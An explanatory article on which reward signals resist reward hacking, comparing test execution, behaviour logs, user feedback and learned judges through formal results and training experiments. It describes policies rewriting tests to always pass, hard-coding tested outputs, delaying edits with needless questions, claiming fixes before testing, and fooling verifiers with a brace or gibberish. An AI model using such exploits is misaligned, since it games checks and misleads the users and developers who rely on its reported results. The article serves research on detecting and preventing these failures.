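# Which reward signals resist reward hacking: code execution, behaviour logs and user feedback compared with learned judges

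## Reward signals and what it means for a policy to alter them

In reinforcement learning, an AI system, called the policy, produces an output, and some process gives that output a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use this method to teach language models to solve mathematics problems, write software and hold conversations that people enjoy. The term "reward signal" covers both the number and the process that produces it.

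The training algorithm receives only the reward, which is a number. If a wrong answer earns a high reward, training makes wrong answers of that kind more common. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning high reward without doing what the designers meant the reward to measure. How easily it happens depends a good deal on where the reward comes from. A developer can have another AI model grade the outputs, or take the reward from outside any model, for instance from a test suite or a log of what customers did. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that developers often assume programmatic checks are robust against hacking, but they object that such checks are narrow. The assumption is appealing because a policy that can influence a model's grading seems unable to rewrite a test result.

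### How a reward changes the policy

A widely adopted training scheme is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It is simple enough to follow by hand. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to train a reasoning model. For each question the policy wrote 16 answers, and a grader gave each answer a reward. The algorithm then computed each answer's advantage:

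$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Answers that scored above the group's average became more likely, and answers below it less likely. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO instead compares the answer with the others in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A cap limits how far one update can shift an answer's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without setting a fixed bound on it.

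Suppose a passing answer gets a reward of 1 and a failing answer gets 0. If 4 of the 16 answers pass, each pass has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one passes, its advantage is about 3.9. If all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards for that question. Training therefore reinforces an answer most strongly when it is the only one of the 16 to pass. If the problem is too hard for the policy, that answer may well be an exploit.

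Because only comparisons within the group count, a grader that ranks two answers in the wrong order can reinforce the worse one. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training AI agents, gives this as a reason that a grader's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is fit for training.

The same formula now applies to agents. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) assigns the reward to a whole trajectory, in which the model reasons, calls tools, reads their output and finally answers. A policy that calls tools has more ways to alter its own reward than one that only writes text.

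### The path of one reward

Between an output and the update that follows from it lie several steps:

1. The output changes something: a file, what appears on a screen, or what a person believes.
2. Some view of the result reaches a grader, which may be a program, a person or a model.
3. The grader turns what it receives into a number.
4. A database stores the number next to the output.
5. The training algorithm reads the stored numbers and updates the policy.

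The policy is meant to act on the first step, but whether it can act on the others depends on how the developers set up the system. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, made training tasks out of real bug fixes on GitHub. Its pipeline separates each fix from the tests that came with it, restores the code to its buggy state, and builds a container with a script that returns pass or fail. The team accepts the script only if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the repaired code. If the policy, while working on the code in the container, can also edit the tests or the script, it can alter the grading as well as fix the bug. A policy that only prints an answer, which a program on another machine compares with the solution, cannot alter the grading this way. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace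 the possibility of tampering to the policy acting in the same environment that computes its reward.

When a human grades the result, the policy largely determines what the grader sees of it. A user who asks for a bug fix and reads "the bug is gone" may have no other evidence when they rate the response.

A policy can also alter its reward signal more slowly, through the data that teaches a grader what to prefer. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how an unwanted habit, such as promoting a brand, can appear alongside good quality in the answers people prefer, so that training on their preferences reinforces the habit too. This can happen without anyone poisoning the data and without the model being aware that it is in training.

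### Four families of signal

An execution-based reward comes from running a program. For mathematics, DeepSeek required the final answer in a fixed format so that a rule could check it. For programming contests, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Proof checkers and timers also provide execution-based rewards.

A behaviour log records what users did with an output. For example, the code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training the suggestion model on these acceptances and rejections. The service handles over 400 million requests a day.

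A user reaction is feedback that someone gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. Some developers group reactions with logs. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) count thumbs, the mood of the next message and a return to the chatbot the following day as user feedback. Reactions and logs are worth separating because they can fail differently. A user can press a button as soon as the answer looks good, while a log can keep recording what happens to the answer afterwards.

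A learned judge is any model that produces the reward. One type is the reward model, a network that developers train on people's preferences or reactions to predict scores for new answers. Another is a general language model instructed to grade answers, often against a checklist called a rubric. The Qwen Team's rubric for web-page tasks had about 26 items per task, most of them about function and content.

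DeepSeek trained its model's reasoning on rules and test cases because it had found reward models susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. It did use reward models for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage. The Qwen Team also considers tests relatively robust, and says they take few resources to run but capture only a small part of what the user wants. It says language-model judges capture more but are vulnerable to a policy that keeps getting stronger. It calls users relatively robust graders too, because they judge answers by actual usefulness. This last claim seems the least secure, since it can hold only for users who find out whether the answer was useful.

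### What "cannot rewrite" leaves open

The claim that a policy cannot rewrite its reward conflates three questions. The first is whether the policy can change the grader or the stored record. The second is whether it can use unintended means, such as persuading a user to be pleased, to change what the grader measures. The third is whether the grader accepts wrong outputs even without interference.

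Everitt and colleagues supply notation that helps to keep these apart. In simplified form, with S for the state of the world, O for the grader's observation of it and R for the reward:

$$O = O(S;\, \Theta^O), \qquad R = R(O;\, \Theta^R)$$

Here Θ^R stands for the settings of the reward function, such as the source code of a test script, and Θ^O for the link between the world and the input that the grader receives. Reward tampering changes Θ^R, or pushes Θ^O outside the range that the designers allowed for. Ordinary gaming changes neither, and instead brings about a state of the world that the reward function scores too highly. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid earns reward for diamonds that it sees in a goal area. If it tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens and walks to the goal, the reward function still works correctly but counts the pictures, so the agent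 collects the maximum reward without moving any diamonds.

Reward tampering is a kind of reward hacking in which the policy alters the grader, its inputs or the stored reward. Engineers can prevent it more directly than other kinds. The policy in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) replaced the checks in a test function with print statements that always passed, but it could do this only because the researchers had deliberately given it write access to the test environment.

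A program that computes rewards can reward the wrong behaviour even when nobody has altered it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress round the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race or altering the game.

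The boat's score came from a fault in the grader. Graders can err by accepting a wrong output, which is a false positive, or by rejecting a correct one, which is a false negative. The Qwen Team treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive. It attributes ordinary false positives to gaps in the tests, and hacking to the policy's active search for a way around the tests. The formula for the advantage doesn't take into account how an output came about, so a patch that passes through a gap by luck is reinforced as much as one written to exploit it. With enough updates, the policy can learn to produce the lucky pattern regularly.

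False negatives can reinforce reward hacking. The Qwen Team found tests that pass only if the output contains a typing error. A correct fix fails such a test, and if every correct fix in the group fails, an answer that passes by any means receives the large advantage given to a group's only success.

Persuasion is harder to classify. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to gather more "likes", and they count this as tampering if the algorithm's task was to serve useful content. In this scenario, the log still accurately records who pressed the button, but the algorithm has changed the user. The user is both the grader and part of the world that the policy is meant to affect, since a good answer pleases its reader too. Access controls can protect the log from the policy, but they don't show whether an answer helped the reader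 or only flattered them.

All of this assumes that one can tell what the designers intended. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure "your ability" to play chess, and the model used a chess engine in all 20 games. When the instructions referred to "your own reasoning", it used the engine in 1 game of 10. Some apparent hacking may therefore be one reading of an ambiguous instruction. Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, objected that this does little to help users in practice, because they need to know before they ask that the system will do the intended thing, and they cannot try every phrasing first. The experiment is small, but it gives readers a reason to check what instructions the policy received before interpreting any reported "hacking rate". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats exploiting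 a learned reward, exploiting visible tests and manipulating the test environment as distinct mechanisms, and advises against combining them into one figure.

### Signals that belong to two families

A reward model trained to predict users' heart reactions, like the one Han and colleagues built, is a learned judge. The policy trains against its predictions, so outputs are rewarded before any user has seen them. The Qwen Team advises against this step for coding agents because a reward model reduces very diverse wishes to a fixed approximation that a stronger policy will exploit. The team's own alternative still relies on a language model, which labelled more than half a million exchanges between engineers and a coding assistant as positive, negative or neutral. The team trained on those labels, so the labelling model's misreadings enter the training data even when the engineers' own judgments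 were sound.

A judge may also grade the trace of an executed program. For web pages, the Qwen Team had a program open the page in a browser, carry out a planned list of clicks and keystrokes, and record what happened. A judge model then scored the recording together with the source code. Menu code that looks right is no longer enough if the recording shows that the menu fails to open, but the score still depends on the model's judgment of whether the page is good.

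Code execution in such a mixture is independent of the policy only to the extent that the program being run is. The Qwen Team built another evaluator, for complete code repositories, that sometimes ran the tests it found in them instead of writing its own. The policy had generated those repositories, including the tests.

In *AgentOmnia*, a router sends each trajectory to rule-based checks, a rubric or both, and a language-model judge replaces any rule-based check that fails to run. Training can therefore continue when a checker breaks, but the policy could in principle influence which grader scores it, because an output that crashes the checker goes to the judge.

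### One bug fix under four graders

Suppose a shop's software drops the last line of every order it exports to a spreadsheet. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent can read and edit the code, run commands and search the web, and it returns a patch with a short message.

| Source of the reward | Exploit that leaves the grader alone | Tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Execution: a test suite runs on the patched code | Hard-code the output for the order used in the tests, or copy the published fix from the web | Rewrite the test so that it always passes |
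| Behaviour log: the edit is still in the code a week later | Ask a needless question whenever the patch might fail, so that there is no edit to remove | Change the entry in the company's log |
| User reaction: a thumbs-up on the message | Announce that the export works before the programmer has tried it | Press the button through the programmer's browser session |
| Learned judge: a language model scores the patch against a rubric | Add long comments and extra checks that look thorough | Edit the rubric or the judge's instructions |

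Some of the exploits in the middle column have appeared in training. The Qwen Team found that 4.3 percent of its bug-fixing trajectories retrieved a ready-made solution, and 72 percent of these passed the tests, compared with 60 percent of all trajectories. Trajectories that interfered with the tests or the test machinery passed less often than average, which the team attributes to having hardened the environment. Cursor reported in March 2026 that its coding agent had learned to delay edits by asking unnecessary questions. When the Qwen Team trained a policy against judges that inspected web pages without operating them, the policy wrote longer and longer style sheets and scripts. An output can exploit a learned judge without resembling good work. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites experiments in which empty characters or malformed tokens exposed weaknesses in model-based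 verifiers.

The remedy for tampering is much the same in every row, which is to keep the grader and its records where the policy has no credentials. The other exploits need separate remedies. Cutting off the web stops the policy from copying the published fix but not from hard-coding, and neither measure prevents a misleading message to the programmer. Exploits that work on one grader also tend to fail on others. A patch that hard-codes the tested order passes the suite, then fails on the first real order with different contents, and the log will probably show the programmer replacing it. The confident message may get a thumbs-up, but it has no effect on the test suite.

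## Formal results on when a reward can be exploited

Keeping a grader out of the policy's reach stops tampering. It would be better still to find a reward that the policy cannot game either, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a reward exists. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is the reward that training uses. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The proxy is hackable if the policy could be either of two versions, π and π′, for which

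$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, this proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans each room or leaves it, because the unrewarded kitchen is never worth more than a rewarded room. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the second robot earns the owner more points.

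Even the two-room proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy scores the first robot higher, at 1 against an average of 0.9, but the owner would prefer the second, at 1.9 against 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, provided the set of possible policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the set includes some policy whose action probabilities can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights. Two rewards that rank policies differently increase in different directions, so some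 small change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The result still holds when only near-optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are considered, since those sets also contain open sets. If the set of policies is finite, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

Language models fall between these cases. Their probabilities vary continuously, but a model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts, so the set of policies it can represent contains no open subset. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that does not. That seems to give little reason to hope that a given test suite is unhackable. The theorem also does not depend on where the reward is computed or stored, so it applies equally to a test suite on a sealed machine and a judge that the policy can flatter.

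The definition is strict, since a reward counts as exploitable if it puts even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training is very unlikely to move between them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, which counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the base policy had.

### Rewards that do not match the state of the world

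An earlier model starts from faulty observations. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add a corruption function C to the standard description of a learning problem:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

Here Ṙ(s) is the true reward in state s, and R̂(s) is the reward that the training algorithm receives. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The same function also describes OpenAI's boat race, although nothing malfunctioned there.

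Without some assumption about C, no learner can do well in every case. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues pair any world with a second one in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ and a different corruption function produces the same readings. A learner receives the same data in both worlds and so behaves the same way, which means it loses in one world whatever true reward it gains in the other. The robot cannot tell from its readings whether the reward for the shower or the reward for baking cakes is false. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) reach a related conclusion about training on checkable answers, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They show that what developers observe during such training is in general not enough to detect the errors that a verifier accepts, and they propose adding separate audits of correctness.

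An ordinary learner can be misled even if only a few states are corrupt, because it observes a state's reward only while in that state and so never gets a reading that contradicts an inflated one. It can correct such errors if it can also observe a state's reward from other states. Everitt and colleagues prove that when at most q states give corrupt readings, the learner can find the true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case the majority reading is correct, so three observing states are enough when at most one is corrupt.

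In this theorem, a state is "safe" if its readings are true, which is a stronger condition than the policy being unable to alter the record. Combining tests, a log and a user's reaction comes closer to the majority vote, provided that the same wrong output does not produce false readings in most of them at once.

Everitt and colleagues' 2019 causal account of tampering shows what is gained by preventing a policy from editing its grader. They draw a diagram with a node for each variable, such as the policy's action, the code it edits, the test script and the reward, and an arrow wherever one variable can influence another. Influencing a variable can be a means to reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. Moving the test script to a machine that the policy cannot write to removes the arrow from the action to the script, so editing the script is no longer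 a way to earn reward, however capable the policy becomes. The path from the action through the code to the reward has to stay because training depends on it, so the policy can still earn reward by hard-coding answers. A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another.

### Feedback on actions that the policy did not take

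Sometimes developers cannot delete the arrow, for instance when feedback comes from a person the system talks to all day. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that removes the gain from tampering, though tampering remains possible. At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the policy. The policy carries out one, a, while a supervisor scores the other, k, and the update uses only the score for k.

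Suppose that action a presses a button that adds c to whatever score the supervisor gives. With δ(s,k) for the supervisor's honest score, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

The last factor is zero because the action probabilities sum to one, so the bonus favours no action on average. In ordinary training, a and k are the same action, so pressing the button earns the bonus for pressing it.

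Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game about collecting apples. The game stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. A standard agent tampered in 78 percent of episodes and collected almost no apples. Training on approval alone, where the supervisor's score already accounts for an action's later consequences, reduced tampering to 18 percent, and decoupling reduced it to 6 percent. An agent trained on the true reward, which gained nothing by moving the blocks, also disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor was far better informed than most human supervisors would be.

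The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount whatever the supervisor is scoring. A phrase that fools a judge violates this condition because it is part of k, the output being scored. Decoupling also adds little when the model already cannot alter the stored reward, because there is no bonus to cancel. It suits signals from outside the model rather poorly. A learned judge can score an output that nobody has used, but a user cannot keep or delete an edit they never received, and testing a patch means running it, which requires an isolated copy of the system.

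### The reward for being right

None of these results takes account of how often a grader errs. Let p be the policy's accuracy, T the grader's true-positive rate (the chance that it accepts a correct output) and F its false-positive rate (the chance that it accepts a wrong one). If an accepted output earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = pT + (1-p)F = F + p\,(T-F)$$

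The slope in p is T − F, so each additional percentage point of accuracy adds T − F percentage points of reward. Being right more often increases the reward as long as T exceeds F.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO responds when the errors are independent coin flips. The average gap in advantage between correct and wrong outputs is then (T − F)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In their simplest model, accuracy changes at the rate

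$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{T-F}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. If T exceeds F, accuracy climbs towards 1, and errors only delay it. If the two are equal, nothing pushes the policy either way, and if F is larger, training destroys whatever ability the policy had.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on Python problems and flipped the test results at random. The model began at about 12.8 percent accuracy and reached 20.8 percent with correct rewards. With T − F = 0.7 it reached 18.6 percent, with T − F = 0 it stayed near its starting point at 13.4 percent, and with T − F = −0.1 it fell to 0.16 percent. These results clearly show the predicted change of direction at zero. The claim that noisy training eventually catches up has less support, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended after 1,410 steps. Under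 the theory, the claim also doesn't hold when training includes a penalty for leaving a reference model, because accuracy then settles where reward and penalty balance, and a noisier grader leaves it lower.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same slope. With T − F = 0.3, the model reached 16.0 percent when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when all were false positives. Division by σ may explain this. At 12.8 percent accuracy, a grader that rejects 70 percent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones gives few rewards, so σ is small and the advantage gap is about 1.6. The gap is about 0.7 for a grader that accepts every correct answer and 70 percent of wrong ones.

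Plesner and colleagues (2026) also found random errors fairly harmless, within limits. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier error, reports that flipping every reward in up to 15 percent of groups kept the best validation reward in Plesner's study within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping the rewards of 10 percent of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that a group of failures still provides no training signal when all its rewards flip, whereas flipping one reward makes a wrong answer the group's only pass.

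### Errors that repeat

Real graders' errors are seldom random. A test suite that misses a bug misses it every time, and Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, describes such an error as "a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task". F is then the share of wrong outputs that the suite fails to catch, which training can raise, so F is no longer a constant of the grader.

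A made-up comparison shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer can choose between a rule with T = 0.86 and F = 0.01 and a judge with T = 0.92 and F = 0.05. The slopes are 0.85 and 0.87, so if all the errors are random, the judge pays slightly more for each gain in accuracy. (Under GRPO this holds at 50 percent accuracy but not at 10 percent, where the rule's advantage gap is 2.9 and the judge's 2.5.)

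Suppose that all of the judge's false positives come from one phrase, which works on every prompt and appears in 5 percent of wrong outputs. An audit before training would measure the same T and F as before. But a policy that always writes the phrase earns a reward of 1 even if its accuracy is zero, while a policy that is always right and never writes it earns 0.92. Once every output contains the phrase, accuracy no longer affects the reward. The rule's errors can be persistent too, but if each one concerns a particular wrong answer to a particular problem, learning it raises the reward only on that problem.

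Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built graders of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums with several decimal numbers, whose answers a program can always check, and deliberately added errors to the reward. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the grader rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

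Systematic false positives did lasting damage. With correct rewards, accuracy reached 85.6 percent. When the grader also accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent, and when the word was "python", it fell to 0.6 percent. After writing "Certainly", the models mostly went on to reason correctly, but with "python" they wrote something resembling a program and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues explain the outcomes by how often the trigger word appears before training and whether outputs containing it are better or worse than average. By the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, only the "python" result would count as reward hacking, because the "Certainly" policy still ended well above its starting accuracy of about 20 percent.

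The starting error rate predicted the damage poorly. Accuracy levelled off when the grader accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Accepting near misses on just one side halved the range of accepted errors, and so lowered F at the start, but it led to worse results, apparently because it taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### Errors without an upper limit

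A pass-or-fail reward of 0 or 1 can be wrong by at most 1. Reward models produce scores with no fixed maximum, and so can rewards based on running time, since a program that skips the work may appear thousands of times faster. The errors in such scores may be heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. The usual safeguard is to penalise the model for drifting from the original, with drift measured as KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward at almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the original model.

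Suppose the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance of an error larger than t. Suppose also that the policy changes only one output in a thousand, drawing it from those with errors above a million. The average reward rises by at least about 1,000, while the KL divergence is at most 0.001 × ln(10¹²), or 0.028. The penalty is therefore tiny, and the other 999 outputs in a thousand are no better than before. If the errors are instead light-tailed and unrelated to quality, weakening the penalty makes the policy more useful. Kwa and colleagues measured several open reward models and found their errors consistent with the light-tailed case.

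### Resampling until something passes

False positives also limit what developers can gain without any training, by drawing answers until one passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, studied this procedure, and Zhang notes that no compute budget lifts the ceiling they found. More attempts make it likelier that something passes, but they do not change the chance that a passing answer is correct:

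$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}$$

For the rule and the judge above, with random errors, the ceiling depends heavily on how hard the problem is for the model:

| Accuracy of a single attempt | Accepted answers that are correct: rule | Accepted answers that are correct: judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% |
| 1% | 46% | 16% |

The same fraction applies to the answers that training reinforces. On problems the policy solves once in a hundred attempts, the judge would reward about five wrong answers for every correct one, even though it has the larger slope.

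### Whether training finds the exploit

Proving that an exploit exists does not establish how likely training is to reach it. In the heavy-tailed example, the outputs with enormous errors had a probability of one in a trillion under the original model, and training can reinforce only outputs that the policy produces. Egashira's longest runs sampled about 128,000 outputs. An exploit that appears once in a million outputs would have had a 12 percent chance of appearing at least once in such a run, and would be almost certain to appear in a run a hundred times as long. The theorems do not give this starting frequency, which depends on the model and its prompts.

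Experimental results have been both worse and better than the formulas predict. In experiments by Lv and colleagues (2025), reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, one Llama model collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were flipped, although T − F was still 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. Zhang trained small models for 400 steps on test suites with persistent gaps, and the share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow.

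## Experiments that change only the verifier

The formulas don't show whether training will find weak points in the verifier, the program or model that decides whether an output is correct. The most direct way to find out is to train the same model several times with the same tasks, algorithm and computing power, changing only the verifier. If one run then goes wrong, the verifier is the most likely cause. Researchers also need a reference reward, a more trusted score that isn't used in training, because the training reward rises whether or not the model is hacking it.

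Experimenters can easily change more than the verifier by accident. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes two runs with the same starting model, algorithm and hardware. The policy rewarded by tests learned to make more tool calls, and the one graded by a language model learned to make fewer. But the two runs also used different sets of tasks, which may explain the difference just as well.

### What the laboratories chose

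In January 2025, DeepSeek said it kept neural reward models out of reasoning training because they are susceptible to hacking and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline. As evidence of hacking, *DeepSeek-R1* reports a run with a reward model for helpfulness, in which the reward rose while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. DeepSeek built this reward model from 66,000 comparisons made by an earlier DeepSeek model, which judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. The policy may have exploited a bias other than answer order or length, or training for helpfulness may have eroded its programming ability. Only a matching run with a different reward could distinguish between these explanations.

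DeepSeek has since returned to learned judges for work that rules cannot check. A correct final answer does not show that a proof is sound, so for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) it trained a language model as a verifier to find faults in proofs, and added a check for faults that the verifier had invented. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped reward models that output only a score and had the policy itself grade answers against rubrics. Training improves the policy's grading and its answers together. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but the updates that change how the policy answers also change how it grades, and only a comparison with a separate judge could show whether that is safe.

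Other developers mixed the two kinds of signal early on. Qwen2.5-Math added a reward model's score to a pass-or-fail reward, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes a verifier that uses a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer, and a later version that reasons at length before it decides. On one of ByteDance's two accuracy measures, the later version scored 99.3 percent and the earlier one 82.7 percent. ByteDance argues that the reasoning also makes the verifier harder to hack.

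### Rules that reject correct answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule-based and model-based verifiers before and during training. They first ran a static test in which each verifier graded a fixed set of answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 answers from several models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each answer by comparing it with the known solution.

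Three widely used rule-based programs almost never accepted a wrong answer. More than 99 percent of the answers they accepted were correct (precision), but on average they accepted about 86 percent of the correct answers (recall). One program, for example, rejected "45°" because the stored solution was π/4.

The 86 percent matches the average for the simplest of the three programs, which mostly compares strings. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, accepted about 93 percent of correct answers. All three did worse on more varied answers, with recall of 78 to 88 percent on the hardest mathematics set and 35 to 58 percent on general science questions. Recall also fell as the models writing the answers became stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

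### One policy under several verifiers

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using eight sampled answers per problem and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. One run used only rules to verify answers. The others used a hybrid verifier, in which a language model re-examines only the answers that the rules reject. The language model can therefore correct a mistaken rejection or accept a wrong answer, but it cannot reject an answer that the rules accepted.

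The table shows the accuracy of each run's best checkpoint. The two mathematics columns show averages over six benchmarks, and the science column shows results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Verifier | Mathematics (DeepScaleR) | Mathematics (Skywork-OR1) | Science (WebInstruct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
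| Rules, then an untuned 1.5B DeepSeek model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then general-verifier, a model tuned by other researchers | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the 1.5B DeepSeek model after tuning by Huang and colleagues | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

False negatives lowered performance. Adding a model that could recognise more correct answers raised scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points over rules alone, and on DeepScaleR more training did not close the gap. The untuned model increased training time by about 26 percent.

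Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same DeepSeek model on about 20,000 grading examples, which improved its results on the static test. The training run with this verifier looked normal until about iteration 450. The training reward then jumped, while the reference reward from GPT-4o fell steeply towards the end. Benchmark accuracy also collapsed, but the table doesn't show this because it gives results for the best checkpoint. The two rewards diverged at around step 400 on the other mathematics dataset and step 200 on the science questions.

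Tuning alone does not explain the failure. General-verifier is also a tuned model that writes out its reasoning, and Huang and colleagues report no hacking in any of its three runs.

### How a single brace passed for 0.3

In most of the exploits, the policy answered with either a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random characters. On one problem, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy wrote only "{". The verifier's reasoning treated this as the set {0.3}, and treated a set containing one number as equivalent to that number. The missing value apparently came from the reference answer in the verifier's instructions. On another problem, the verifier accepted a string of gibberish as equivalent to 2039191. Like the word "Certainly" in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, these tricks don't depend on the problem.

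The static test could not reveal this weakness because its answers came from models that were trying to solve the problems. On the DeepScaleR answers, the hybrid had 98.6 percent precision and 96.8 percent recall with the untuned model, and 98.3 percent precision and 97.3 percent recall with the tuned one. Despite these similar figures, only one of the two runs collapsed. The tuning examples also came from attempts at real problems, so they did little to train the verifier to reject nonsense.

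Huang and colleagues next tested the verifiers on 471 problems paired with 13 kinds of fake answer, including symbols, gibberish and sentences such as "The answer is correct". On average, the untuned DeepSeek model accepted the fakes 12.3 percent of the time and the tuned one 18.8 percent. The untuned model was more likely to accept gibberish, however, doing so 20.8 percent of the time compared with 10.6 percent for the tuned model. Even so, the policy exploited gibberish only against the tuned model.

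Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the untuned model. That seems doubtful, since the same starting policy found both tricks when trained against the tuned model. The difference may be partly due to chance, because the paper reports only one run for each combination. The prompts may also have contributed. The printed prompt for untuned models included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as a random string, while the prompt for tuned models included the original question but no such instruction. If training used these prompts, the two runs differed in more than the tuning. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) follows up by studying which of the published patterns a policy exploits against a given judge, so that developers can screen judges before training.

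### Verifiers that give only a verdict

The verifiers described so far are generative, meaning they write out some reasoning before they decide. A discriminative verifier outputs only its verdict. The fake answers fooled two discriminative verifiers, both called xVerify, 0.1 and 0.4 percent of the time. Larger size cannot explain these low rates, because the smaller xVerify model has half a billion parameters, fewer than any generative verifier in the test.

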